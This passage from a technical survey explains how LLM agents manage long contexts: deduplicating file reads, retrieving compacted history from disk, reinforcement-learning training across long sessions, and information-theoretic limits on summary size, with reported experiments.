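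Agents can also avoid collecting outdated text. When an agent reads a file, edits it and reads it again, the history contains two versions. In *CORVUS*, Zheng, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) found that 26% of one agent's file reads were repeats. Their software keeps a list of the files in use and shows the model only the current version of each. Across four models, this reduced input tokens by 9% to 50%, and the models solved about as many tasks as they did without it.

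### Retrieving what the agent has dropped

An agent can recover details lost in compaction if the software saves the full history on disk. In *MatClaw*, Zhang and Yakobson (2026) built a materials science agent that runs simulations over several days. At every step, the model writes a one-line summary along with its code. When the history exceeds a cap, such as 200,000 tokens for models with an advertised window of 1 million, the software trims older tool outputs and removes the oldest messages. If the agent later needs an exact file path or setting, it scans the summaries and loads the full text of the relevant step.

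This method needs no separate call to write a summary, and a poor summary line makes a detail harder to find but doesn't delete it. However, the agent must still notice that something is missing. Zhang and Yakobson demonstrate the method as part of a complete agent, so it is unclear how much the retrieval contributes.

### Training in long sessions

Froger and colleagues argue that models handle long sessions badly because their training consists of single tasks. They trained Muse Glimmer-30B, a 30-billion-parameter model, by reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour that earns a reward more likely. In their method, Seq-RL, the model starts from a saved session of about 100,000 tokens, including old failures and summaries, and then does six more tasks in a row. The reward for task $i$ combines its own score $r_i$ with the average score of the tasks after it:

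$$R_i = 0.85\, r_i + 0.15 \cdot \frac{1}{6-i}\sum_{j=i+1}^{6} r_j \quad (i < 6), \qquad R_6 = r_6.$$

The second part rewards the model for leaving behind a useful history. To find out which ingredient mattered, they trained other copies on the same tasks without the saved session, without the sequence of six, or without either. All the training tasks were assistant tasks like those in GAIA2, so the coding benchmark tests whether the skill transfers:

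| Training | Coding, fresh (%) | Coding, long session (%) | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 45.8 | 25.6 | −20.2 |
| Single tasks | 46.3 | 24.4 | −21.9 |
| Single tasks after a saved session | 47.6 | 41.3 | −6.3 |
| Six tasks in a row, no saved session | 47.6 | 36.9 | −10.7 |
| Seq-RL (both) | 48.0 | 42.0 | −6.0 |

Most of the accuracy gain came from practising after a long history. The sequence of tasks mainly made the agent more efficient, and it used 21% to 41% fewer output tokens than when trained with the saved session alone. The trained model also checked its work more, spending 2.7 turns per task on tests in long coding sessions, compared with 1.1 for the original.

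Even so, the share of coding tasks the model solved in all three runs was 12.1 points lower in long sessions than in fresh ones. The experiment covers only this model, which lost far more in long sessions than the three larger models, so the larger models might gain less from such training. The training also requires access to the model's weights and about 25,000 hours of computing on high-end graphics processors.

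### What no summary can preserve

Better training can improve summaries only up to a point, because a short text can't hold unlimited information. Tirmazi and colleagues make this precise by treating compaction as a message between two people. Alice has the full history $X$ and must send Bob one message of at most $B$ bits. Bob then receives a question $q$ that Alice hasn't seen and must answer it from the message alone:

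$$\text{answer} = \text{Int}(\text{Cond}(X),\, q), \qquad |\text{Cond}(X)| \le B.$$

Here Cond is the step that writes the summary and Int is the later model call that reads it. The one-way communication complexity of the problem is the smallest $B$ that keeps the error rate below a chosen level. Tirmazi and colleagues prove that the minimum size of a summary equals this number, because any way of compacting is also a strategy for Alice and Bob, and any such strategy is also a way of compacting, with the same errors. Known results about one-way communication therefore apply directly to summaries.

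Suppose an agent has gone through a list of $N$ insurance claims and must later be able to tell whether any given claim was on it. If there are $U$ possible claim numbers, a summary that never errs needs at least

$$\log_2 \binom{U}{N} \ge N \log_2 \frac{U}{N}$$

bits. When $U$ is much larger than $N$, this is nearly as long as the list itself, however clever the model.

Under the theory, summaries can also take less space than methods that only select parts of the history, such as masking. Suppose the task is to record which of 1,024 possible items appeared, and each item takes 10 bits to write down. A summary can use one bit per item, for 1,024 bits in total. A method that can only keep or drop whole items needs up to 10,240 bits, because it must have room for all of them. In general, selecting can require $\log_2 n$ times as much space as summarising for $n$ items. This compares the best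 possible methods, but in the experiments by Lindenbauer and colleagues, real summaries did no better than masking.

Tirmazi and colleagues measured how far one real system is from the best possible. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a list of 15,000 web addresses, about 500,000 tokens long, and had Anthropic's compaction service summarise it. The instructions stated that later questions would only ask whether a given address was on the list. In three trials, 51%, 54% and 56% of the answers were wrong, which is no better than guessing. With the full list in the context, the error rate was 2%.

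The summaries were about 14,000 bits long, less than one bit per address, and mostly described what kinds of addresses the list contained. At that size, even a perfect method would be wrong on about 26% of the questions. A Bloom filter, a standard data structure for such lists, would be wrong on about 32%. By the paper's formula, a filter of about 100,000 bits would cut the error to 2% and still be about 70 times smaller than the list. A small program can read such a filter, though a language model may not be able to.

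The proof covers one compaction, which is the best case because later compactions can only lose more of the summary. It applies only to information the agent can't get elsewhere. If the agent saves the list of claims to a file before compaction, the summary needs to include only the file's name and purpose, and the agent can search the file when someone asks about a claim.
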